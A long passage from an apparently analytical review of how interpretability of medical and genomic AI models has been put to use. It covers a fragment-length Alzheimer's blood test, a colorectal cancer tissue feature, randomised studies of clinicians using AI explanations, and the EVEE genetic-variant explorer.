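With about 31 candidates for each of the 81 people, many would separate patients from controls by chance. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's disease, about 124 would pass a significance test at the 5% level.

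The team therefore used bootstrapping. In each of 100 rounds, they drew 81 people at random from the original 81, with repeats allowed, and selected the most useful candidates. They kept the 11 candidates that came up in at least 90 rounds and put them into a logistic regression. Bootstrapping removes candidates that depend on one or two unusual people. It can't remove a coincidence that runs through the whole group, because each round reuses about 51 of the same 81 people, so finding one requires data from new people.

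The measures also had to work across laboratories. Different equipment can make all the fragments in a sample look longer or shorter, so the team replaced each value with its rank among the regions in the same person. Suppose three regions have median lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. If a laboratory's method made every fragment look 5 letters shorter, the medians would be 155, 160 and 165, but the ranks would still be 1, 2 and 3. The model therefore learns which regions have relatively short fragments, not whether a person's fragments are short overall.

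Among the 11 chosen measures, the share of fragments shorter than the 147-letter core appeared especially often, which fits the idea that the disease produces truncated fragments. The informative regions came from all four cell types in the analysis, which included neural and immune cells, and some lay near known Alzheimer's risk genes. Their closeness to these genes is weak support, however, because Prima Mente had chosen all 354 regions for their relevance to the disease. A fairer test would be whether the informative regions are near risk genes more often than the rest of the 354.

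### What 25 people can show

The new people came from the OPTIMA cohort, which differed from the first cohort in age, method of diagnosis, and how staff collected and sequenced the samples. For comparison, Goodfire used the same selection procedure to build models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The 95% interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

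| Inputs to the simple model | AUROC on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The full Pleiades model had an AUROC of 0.82 in its original preprint, according to *BioByte 146* from the newsletter Decoding Bio. The two tests may have involved different people, but the simple model seems to perform nearly as well.

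Goodfire concludes that fragment length "generalizes better" than the earlier kinds of biomarker. The interval for length lies entirely above 0.5, which is reasonable evidence that length carries some signal in this cohort. The evidence that length does better than methylation is weaker, because the methylation interval includes 0.5 and extends to 0.79. Methylation might be useless, or it might work as well as length appears to.

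The intervals are so wide because each person has a large effect on the AUROC. Suppose 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a control. The length model would rank about 122 of those pairs correctly and the methylation model about 86. Adding methylation and cell type to length raises the AUROC by 0.06, or about nine pairs. A single patient moving up past nine controls could produce that gain.

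The two models should be compared using an interval for the difference between their scores, because their separate intervals can overlap even if one model is better. Goodfire could get this interval by repeatedly resampling the 25 people and scoring both models each time. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two results as independent, gives a range of about −0.09 to 0.55 around the observed gap of 0.23. The real interval may be narrower, since both models were tested on the same people. On the same assumptions, a test would need about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.23, and about 500 for a gap of 0.10.

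Goodfire also built its own methylation model rather than using one of the published tests. *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection*, a 2025 preprint that Goodfire cites as earlier work, trained its classifiers on a methylation atlas of six types of human neural cell. The 0.55 is little evidence of how well the preprint's test would have done on the same 25 people.

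### What else could explain the result

Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can't show whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the data was collected. The second cohort makes some artifacts less likely, because a quirk of one sequencing run would have to recur in the same direction to help the model classify new people. But differences in how samples are handled could recur. If patients usually give blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers give it next door to the laboratory, patients' samples will wait longer to be processed in both cohorts.

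When blood sits in the tube, white blood cells break down and release their own DNA. Liu and colleagues report that this happens in EDTA tubes, a common type, and that the choice of tube can change the distribution of fragment lengths. The ranking step wouldn't fully correct for the extra DNA, because it comes from immune cells and so could change the lengths in some regions more than in others.

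Macías and colleagues found this sort of problem in a study of 35 Alzheimer's patients and 35 controls. Long pieces of DNA, which were probably not true cell-free DNA, were a major source of variation between samples. The researchers measured more of this DNA in patients (55%) than in controls (42%), though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The amount also correlated with measured methylation. If the Oxford and OPTIMA samples contained different amounts of such DNA, that could be why Goodfire's methylation model did badly on the second cohort.

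Meals and age are further possibilities. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of eating and fell again by two hours. Age seems to have little effect on the overall distribution of fragment lengths, but it does change the pattern at particular places in the genome, which Goodfire's model uses. Prima Mente matched the first cohort for age, so age is mainly a concern if the patients and controls within the OPTIMA cohort differed in age.

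Other illnesses can change DNA fragments too. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found relatively more fragments of 300 to 400 letters in people after a stroke. The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026) describes a test that detects early liver scarring from fragment patterns and may also detect other chronic diseases.

To check whether the signal was specific to Alzheimer's disease, Goodfire ran its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and controls. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, so the classifier didn't detect Parkinson's disease. This counts against the idea that it responds to brain disease in general. However, it might have failed because a different laboratory prepared the samples. Including some Alzheimer's patients in the same dataset would have shown whether the classifier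 still worked on that laboratory's samples. The test also covered only one other disease, and Heuer (2024) found shorter fragments in two separate groups of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

A biologist or neurologist on the team could turn each of these doubts into an experiment:

| Rival explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
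|---|---|---|
| Delay before processing | Split each person's blood into several tubes and process them after 1, 6 and 24 hours | The same person's score changes with the delay |
| Sequencing batch | Sequence stored samples again, with patients and controls mixed at random in every batch | The AUROC falls towards 0.5 |
| Meals | Take blood from the same people before a standard meal, then 30 minutes and two hours after it | Scores change after the meal |
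| Age | Score healthy people aged 60 to 90 | Scores rise with age, and patients score no higher than controls of the same age |
| Stroke or chronic illness | Score people who have these conditions but no sign of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans or spinal fluid | They score as high as Alzheimer's patients |
| Nerve cell death in general | Score people with ALS and other dementias, with Alzheimer's patients in the same batches | All the groups score high |

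The first and third experiments are cheap because each person serves as their own control, and neither experiment needs patients. If the signal held up in all six experiments, the companies would still have to find out how the disease changes the fragments. They could grow neurons and microglia (the brain's immune cells) in the laboratory, expose them to the proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease, and measure the DNA the cells release as they die.

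### Was it the first major finding of its kind?

Goodfire's web page *Life Sciences* calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a foundation model. BPNet and the antibiotic networks had already led to findings that experiments confirmed, but they were trained for particular tasks, not as foundation models. InterPLM had used a protein foundation model to spot a missing database label in 2024, though few people would call that major.

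The word "major" is premature. The research post calls the work "an early proof-of-concept" and describes the length model's generalization to the second cohort as "moderate". The website leaves out both qualifications and says the result outperformed earlier classes of biomarker. On the scale of evidence used earlier, the simple classifier is a real attempt at level 5, because anyone with the sequencing data could use it without Pleiades. But the team hasn't ruled out the main confounders, as level 3 requires, and no experiment has tested a prediction about the disease itself.

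The finding is also less new than the phrase "novel class of biomarkers" suggests. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which Alzheimer's patients had less DNA than healthy older people at the usual peak fragment lengths of about 166 and 500 letters. Macías and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later found no significant difference in median length (167 letters in patients and 165 in controls). This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the ranking step removes overall differences and keeps only those between regions. Goodfire's narrower claim, that nobody had systematically studied fragment patterns in Alzheimer's disease, may well be correct.

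Interpretability helped the team choose which signal to try first. They had expected methylation to matter most, but the nine features gave them a reason to start with fragment length. The simple model they then built used only standard statistics, and biologists already knew the significance of 147 and 167 letters. A researcher who had worked on cancer blood tests might have tried fragment length without looking inside Pleiades. To measure what the interpretability work added, the companies could give the same 81 samples to such a researcher and see which signals they tried first.

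### After January 2026

Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and according to the customer story, a publication will follow. Neither company appears to have published the results by early December. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 conference paper on Pleiades, mentions cell-free DNA in its abstract but not Alzheimer's disease. There has been little outside comment. Decoding Bio summarised the work favourably in its newsletter but didn't discuss how wide the intervals were.

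Prima Mente may have access to enough patients for a better test. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Pleiades is part of a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, and the company is also collecting blood and brain tissue in long-term studies. GEN reports that the full model detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate, which rose to 97% when combined with protein markers such as p-tau217. GEN doesn't give the rate for the proteins alone, so a neurologist can't tell from these figures how much the DNA adds.

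To settle whether length generalizes better, the companies should fix the 11 measures and their weights before they see data from a new study. They should also run the protein test and a published methylation test on the same people and report an interval for each difference.

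## Putting findings and explanations into use

A team can use what a model has learned in two ways. It can teach people the finding so that they can apply it without the model, or show them explanations of the model's outputs while they work. The fragment-length test for Alzheimer's disease is an attempt at teaching, since a laboratory could run it without Pleiades. To check whether teaching works, a team has to test whether other people can recognise the finding and whether their readings predict anything in new patients. If the team provides explanations instead, it has to compare people's decisions with and without them, including in cases where the model is wrong.

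### Tumour cells next to fat

The best example of teaching comes from colorectal cancer. After surgeons remove a tumour that hasn't spread to the lymph nodes (stage II), chemotherapy helps only a small group of patients, and doctors struggle to identify them. Most patients whose cancer has reached the lymph nodes (stage III) get chemotherapy, but the type and duration depend partly on the prognosis.

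*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts survival from microscope slides of the tumour. The team came mainly from Google Health and the Medical University of Graz in Austria, which supplied the slides. They developed the model on slides from 3,652 patients, labelled only with how long each patient had lived and whether the cancer had killed them. On two further groups of 1,239 and 738 patients, its AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 and 0.69.

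The researchers then tried to find out what the risk scores reflected. Features that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and depth, explained only 18% of the variation in the scores. So they used a second model, which judges how similar two images look, to sort small patches of the slides into 200 clusters. Together, the amounts of these clusters in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in one group and 80% in the other. Ten of the clusters explained about 60%, and three pathologists examined and described samples from these ten. One cluster consisted partly of out-of-focus images, the sort of artifact a pathologist can spot immediately.

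The cluster with the highest risk scores showed small groups of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat. Its patches had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster and 1.03 for patches where the tumour had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a well-known sign of poor prognosis. The amount of this "tumour adipose feature" alone predicted survival almost as well as the whole model (AUROC 0.66 versus 0.68).

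The presence of tumour cells next to fat predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category. Depth was an obvious confounder because there is fat outside the bowel's muscular wall, and tumour cells next to it might just mean that the tumour has grown deep, which doctors already take into account.

Because the clusters came from a separate model, they describe the survival model's scores, not its internal computation. That would be a weakness in an audit, but it matters much less for teaching, because pathologists can test the feature directly on patients.

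Wulczyn and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise the feature by asking five people whether each of 200 patches contained it. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Recognising the feature in a patch evidently doesn't require years of training in pathology.

### Two pathologists in Monza

Scoring a patient is harder than labelling a patch, because a pathologist has to search every slide and decide how much of the feature there is. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested patient scoring on 258 consecutive patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, used ordinary glass slides and microscopes, without software.

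The pathologists trained by discussing example patches from the first study and looking at the feature at several magnifications. They then scored some archived cases from their own hospital together to agree on scoring cutoffs. For the study, each pathologist worked alone, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and classified the feature as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread. They settled their disagreements together afterwards.

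The two agreed on the exact category for 72% of patients. They agreed 90% of the time on whether the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. This compares well with established features. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of blood or lymph vessels on standard slides, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the tumour's edge.

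The table shows hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death in each group with the rate among patients without the feature. The ratios are adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46 to 1.78) | 0.62 (0.14 to 2.73) |
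| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.84) | 0.79 (0.23 to 2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (40%), compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, grade and several other known factors.

The result is weaker in the main analysis that the researchers set in advance, which counted the feature as present if it was in several places or widespread. Defined this way, the feature predicted death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.55) but not clearly death from the cancer (1.86, with an interval of 0.95 to 3.62). This may be because patients with the feature in several places did no worse than those without it, as the table shows. The researchers had also planned to compare the four categories, after seeing pilot data from 200 cases,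 but the "widespread" cut-off should still be tested on new patients. Only 36 patients were known to have died of the cancer. Both pathologists were also authors of the paper, so pathologists elsewhere may agree less often.

### Would pathologists have found it anyway?

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had described almost the same feature without a model. They called it SARIFA and defined it as tumour cells touching fat cells directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked how far the two features overlap. Of 175 published patches with the Google feature, 66.9% also met the stricter SARIFA definition. None of 125 patches without the Google feature did.

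The stricter definition, which requires tumour cells to touch fat, may be the better one. Among 138 patients without such contact, 45 had tumour cells near fat, and their survival was not significantly worse than that of the rest. The group was small, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. But it shows how experts can improve on a model's finding. The image-similarity model had grouped patches that looked alike, and pathologists could then ask whether it mattered that the cells were touching.

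There is now much more evidence for the pathologists' version. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome*, combined seven groups of patients (5,932 people) and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55 to 2.01). This supports treating tumour contact with fat as a real warning sign. It also makes it harder to credit interpretability with a discovery nobody else would have made, since both lines of research reported their results on colorectal cancer in 2021.

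All the studies in that analysis looked back at past patients, and none tested whether using the feature to choose a treatment helps anyone. In 2024 the Augsburg group knew of no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning that had entered routine practice. One possible trial would score stage II patients after surgery and randomly assign those with direct contact to chemotherapy or observation. If chemotherapy didn't help them more than it helps other stage II patients, the feature would still predict survival but would be of little use in choosing a treatment.

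### Explanations next to a biased model

Many hospitals can't wait for researchers to find a pattern that people can learn to see, and some models use patterns that nobody can learn to see. The alternative is to show clinicians an explanation with each output so that they might notice when the model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this works in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

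Each participant saw descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. The researchers used a standard model for three of the six and a deliberately biased model for the other three. They randomly assigned 226 participants to also see image-based explanations of the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without explanations.

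The researchers made the bias easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points.

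| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or made things slightly worse. They clearly didn't come close to restoring the lost accuracy, which would have taken more than 11 points. Most of that loss came from lower specificity, meaning that participants more often diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

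On these averages, predictions without explanations would do more harm than good if the model were biased for more than about 20% of patients, because a biased prediction lowers accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raises it. A hospital can estimate that percentage by testing the model on its own patients, which seems a more dependable safeguard than asking busy doctors to spot the bias from a highlighted rib.

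The study used an online survey, so participants couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague. They were also fairly young (median age 34). Radiologists, who regularly read X-rays, might have understood the highlighted areas better.

### Do written reasons work better?

Language models can produce written explanations, which should be easier to check than a highlighted area. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. Of the other three, one saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, one saw its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, and one saw a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

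The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors.

Some of their results don't fit this conclusion well. GPT-4 was more accurate when it argued step by step, with 80% of its diagnoses correct, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its lists. Radiologists shown the step-by-step explanations may therefore have done better because the advice was better. In cases where the advice was equally good in all formats, these explanations had no significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still favoured them, so it is unclear whether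 the format itself helped.

When both the diagnosis and the reasons in the advice were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with a step-by-step argument and 30.6% with little or no explanation. The arguments therefore don't seem to have helped them catch mistakes. Radiologists did worse with lists of possible diagnoses, following the wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives is supposed to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early.

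Models newer than GPT-4 would make fewer mistakes on such cases and so raise the accuracy of everyone who used them, but that wouldn't show whether doctors notice the mistakes that remain. A model's written argument can help a radiologist judge whether a diagnosis is clinically plausible, but it may not describe how the model reached that diagnosis.

### Preference, trust and accuracy

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking clinicians which they like. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital, with three kinds of explanation. These were a chart of Shapley values, a small decision tree, and a network diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another. The doctors liked the Shapley chart best overall. Two doctors who thought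 aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on it and more than 30 on the tree.

These preferences varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose the Shapley chart 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already have in their heads.

The same doctors agreed with the prediction in 86 of 100 assessments, even though they knew that some predictions were wrong. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. At most 50 of the agreements could have been with correct predictions, so the doctors must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

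The study shows that doctors can like an explanation without using it to catch errors. It doesn't prove that the explanations misled them, because no group saw the predictions without explanations. The cases with wrong predictions also came last and were harder. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, when an overstretched hospital may have sent home a patient who needed a bed.

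For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a planned warning system for heart failure. Participants again preferred Shapley charts, because they could read them quickly, and found short if-then rules too superficial. They also valued counterfactual explanations based on changes in laboratory values, because these seemed to suggest what to do. Haas and colleagues warn that doctors need to interpret counterfactuals carefully before basing treatment on them. The "what if" tools in Zurich raised the same problem.

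In a study by Bienefeld and colleagues, clinicians in Zurich found a heat map of Shapley values useless, so the display probably matters as much as the method. Haas and colleagues suggest starting with a quick overview and letting users open more detail.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured several of these things separately. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with similar images from the training data. The model's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The table shows what the explanation added.

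| Measure | What it captures | Estimate only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure people are of their own answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Trust | Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Reliance | How far people move towards the model's answer, where 1 is all the way | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | How often people rely on the model when it is better than they are, and don't when it is worse | 65.8% | 69.2% |
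| Accuracy | Average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically significant, so a team that measured confidence alone might have called the explanation a success. On average, the participants would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model, whose error was 9.4 days.

The averages also hide large differences between people. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderately useful predictor.

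The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a larger study of brain scans that found a similar pattern. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but this further gain could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

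Other evidence is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that varied whether the AI's advice was right. Clinicians were better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when they were given explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate but also less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. Explanations can apparently improve average performance while making some of the model's errors harder to catch.

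A team that wants to test its explanation should compare showing doctors the prediction and explanation with showing them the prediction alone, not with giving them no AI, and include enough cases where the model is wrong. It should also test a fake explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers made one by shuffling the explanation's scores among the inputs, without telling the doctors. If doctors do just as well with the shuffled scores, the content of the real explanation isn't helping them.

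Testing whether an explanation makes clinicians more accurate requires many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70%, a team would need about 1,400 independent assessments in each group. In practice it would need more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A study of ten clinicians can show that a chart is confusing, but it is rarely large enough to show whether the chart improves care.

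### Are explanations a "false hope"?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam anticipated many of these results in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Their target is the explanation that software adds to an opaque model's output for one patient. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Such an explanation only approximates what the model did, and may be wrong about it.
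2. Even if it is accurate, the user has to guess what it means, and people tend to assume that the model reasoned as they would.
3. An explanation can make people trust a model too much and look less carefully for errors.
4. What patients need is a model that works, and testing shows this more directly than an explanation does.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that regulators and hospitals shouldn't require explanations for individual decisions. They call thorough testing "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). They still think explanation methods can help developers look for faults in a model.

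**Explanations are approximations.** Shapley values add up to the model's output by design. Bergomi and colleagues report that Shapley explanations agreed with the model's output in 50 out of 50 cases, but this check would be very hard to fail, and it doesn't show that the credit went to the right inputs. Using a transparent model, such as the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built, is a better answer to Ghassemi and colleagues' objection. The objection doesn't apply to such models because the explanation is the model itself, though people can still misread them.

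The criticism that users have to guess what an explanation means is most convincing for saliency maps, which revealed very little in the skin cancer audit. It is less convincing for a chart labelled "oxygen level: +8 points", or for a pair of images that differ only in the colour of a mole.

The evidence that explanations reduce vigilance is mixed. The radiologists who overruled fewer errors when they had heat maps support the claim, but in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did no measurable harm, and the main problem was that they didn't help. The effect may depend on how the explanations are designed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, summarizing an earlier review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, reports that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing ones can have no effect or lower it. Higher trust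 is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

Testing is a more direct way than explanations to establish how often a model is right on average. The best argument for explanations is that a doctor also has to decide whether a particular patient is an exception. Haas and colleagues argue that explanations let clinicians compare the factors behind a prediction with what they know about the patient and the ward, and override the model if necessary. For example, a doctor who sees that a high risk score comes mostly from a potassium level can check whether the blood sample was damaged. An attentive doctor could plausibly do this, but the trials so far give little sign that most doctors do it reliably.

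As a safety measure, testing therefore has a stronger case than explanations, at least for images. Duke's hospital took roughly this approach with Sepsis Watch, which it tested at length but did not explain. This isn't an argument against teaching people what a model found. The pathologists in Monza were looking at the tissue themselves, so they didn't have to trust a model or guess what it meant.

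Legal requirements may limit the choice. Haas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, which often include clinical ones. A hospital legally required to provide explanations should still test the model on the assumption that doctors will ignore them.

### EVEE: explanations for 4.2 million variants

Genetics combines the two routes, because a specialist who reads an explanation of a DNA variant may also learn something about the gene. When a child has symptoms of a rare disease, a genetic counsellor looks up the child's variants in ClinVar, a public database. Many entries list the variant only as "of uncertain significance", which gives the family no answer.

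In April 2026, Goodfire and Mayo Clinic released the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), a free website that gives a prediction and a possible explanation for each of ClinVar's 4.2 million variants. About 2 million of these variants are of uncertain significance. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes how EVEE works. It relies on Evo 2, a foundation model that other researchers trained on DNA from all branches of life but not on differences between people.

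1. Evo 2 processes the normal DNA sequence and the sequence with the variant, and the software compares the model's internal values for the two.
2. A probe uses this difference to estimate whether the variant causes disease.
3. Other probes, trained on known annotations, estimate whether a stretch of DNA contains, say, a splice site (where the cell cuts and joins its RNA copy of a gene) or codes for a particular part of a protein. The change in each estimate shows what the variant may disrupt.
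4. A language model turns these changes, the disease estimate and facts about the gene into a short written explanation.

The last step exists because the *EVEE* dataset (2026) has about 4,900 probe outputs for each variant, far too many for a counsellor to read.

#### How good are the predictions?

The disease probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on about 839,000 variants that change a single DNA letter. The preprint, *EVEE* (Pearce and colleagues, 2026), gives the number of variants as 833,000. The probe reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training data included none.

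These figures come from variants that experts have already classified, which are probably easier than the uncertain ones. Mixing types of variant also raises the figures. Variants that cut a protein short are usually harmful and those that leave it unchanged are usually harmless, so a tool that knew only the type would already do well. But Goodfire reports that the probe also beats other tools within types. The probe also did well on experiments that measured the effects of many changes to four genes, including the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. These results are better evidence because the answers came from a laboratory and not from ClinVar.

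#### How good are the explanations?

Goodfire had a language model grade the explanations for 154 well-studied variants on whether they covered the mechanism, got the biology right and were specific. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations based only on basic facts about the variant. The probes' outputs therefore seem to have improved the explanations.

The score is weak evidence that the explanations would help a clinician. A language model used as a grader may favour fluent text typical of language models, and may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the explanations. For well-studied variants, the writing model may also have taken the mechanism from published papers, which don't exist for most uncertain variants. A counsellor could agree with the grader that an explanation is clear and specific, yet become too confident in a wrong prediction.

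A better test would use variants that were uncertain when Goodfire built the tool but that experts have since classified using new evidence from families or laboratories. Three groups of counsellors could see either the disease score alone, the score with its explanation, or the score with an explanation based on a different variant's probe outputs. The team would count how often each group classified variants correctly and how often a wrong score misled them. No such study of EVEE seems to exist yet.

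#### Why the probes find only known mechanisms

Each probe learns from examples that biologists have already labelled, so the probes can show that a variant disrupts a splice site, but not that it disrupts a feature nobody has labelled. A variant might, for example, cause disease by changing how a stretch of DNA folds, in a way that nobody has catalogued. The disease probe might still give it a high score, because Evo 2 may have learned that evolution rarely changes this stretch. The other probes would show little change, or a small change in whichever known feature is nearby. The language model would then have to write an explanation from those outputs, and might attribute the disease to the wrong feature.

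A high disease score with no large change in any other probe would be a useful warning sign. EVEE's users could collect variants with this pattern as candidates for new biology instead of asking for an explanation. Goodfire suggests sparse autoencoders for finding new biology, since they don't need labels. It calls all of EVEE's explanations hypotheses that need expert review and experiments.

#### What outside users report

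The outside evidence so far is about Evo 2, not EVEE. *Evo 2 Predicts Cardiomyopathy-Associated Variants and Elucidates Their Underlying Mechanisms* (2026) applies the model to variants in genes linked to cardiomyopathy, a group of heart muscle diseases, and reports an AUROC of 0.983. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that matched structures typical of heart muscle proteins, such as the part that binds actin, one of the filaments that make muscle contract. These features also responded to mutations known to damage those structures.

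The group also found a feature for the DNA pattern bound by TBX5, a protein that controls genes in the heart. Evo 2 correctly predicted how a single-letter change affects this binding, but only after further training on labelled examples. These findings are encouraging because a second team found meaningful features in the same model with a method that doesn't depend on labels. But the features described match known biology, and the study tested the model's predictions without testing whether they helped cardiologists make better decisions. The group could next choose a variant whose medical significance is uncertain and that strongly affects one of these features, predict which part of the protein it damages, and test that prediction in heart muscle cells.

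## Collaborations that failed and the checks that would have caught it

Unlike Evo 2's heart features, which matched known biology, some of the features that mattered most to the models in a well-known 2020 cancer study were microbes that don't live in people. *Nature* published the study, the researchers founded a company based on it, and other papers had cited it 610 times when the journal retracted it in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). Detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays and gene networks derived from single-cell models failed in related ways. A check that takes hours or days could have exposed each of these three problems.

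### Microbes in tumours

In 2017 Gregory Poore, a medical and doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, asked whether microbial DNA in the blood could show who has cancer and which kind. He took the question to Rob Knight, who directs the university's Center for Microbiome Innovation. *Microbial DNA in Patient Blood May be Tell-Tale Sign of Cancer* (Buschman, 2020) describes the team they assembled, which included microbiologists, cancer doctors and people who could train models. Oncologists at the university's cancer centre supplied blood plasma from 100 patients, and an HIV research centre supplied plasma from 69 healthy volunteers.

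Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, 2020) looked for microbial sequences in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours. Sequencing machines read all the DNA or RNA in a sample, including any from bacteria and viruses. The team counted the microbial sequences in 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer and trained models to recognise each type from the counts. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. Using plasma samples, a model detected 86% of the lung cancer patients and didn't misidentify any healthy volunteers as having cancer.

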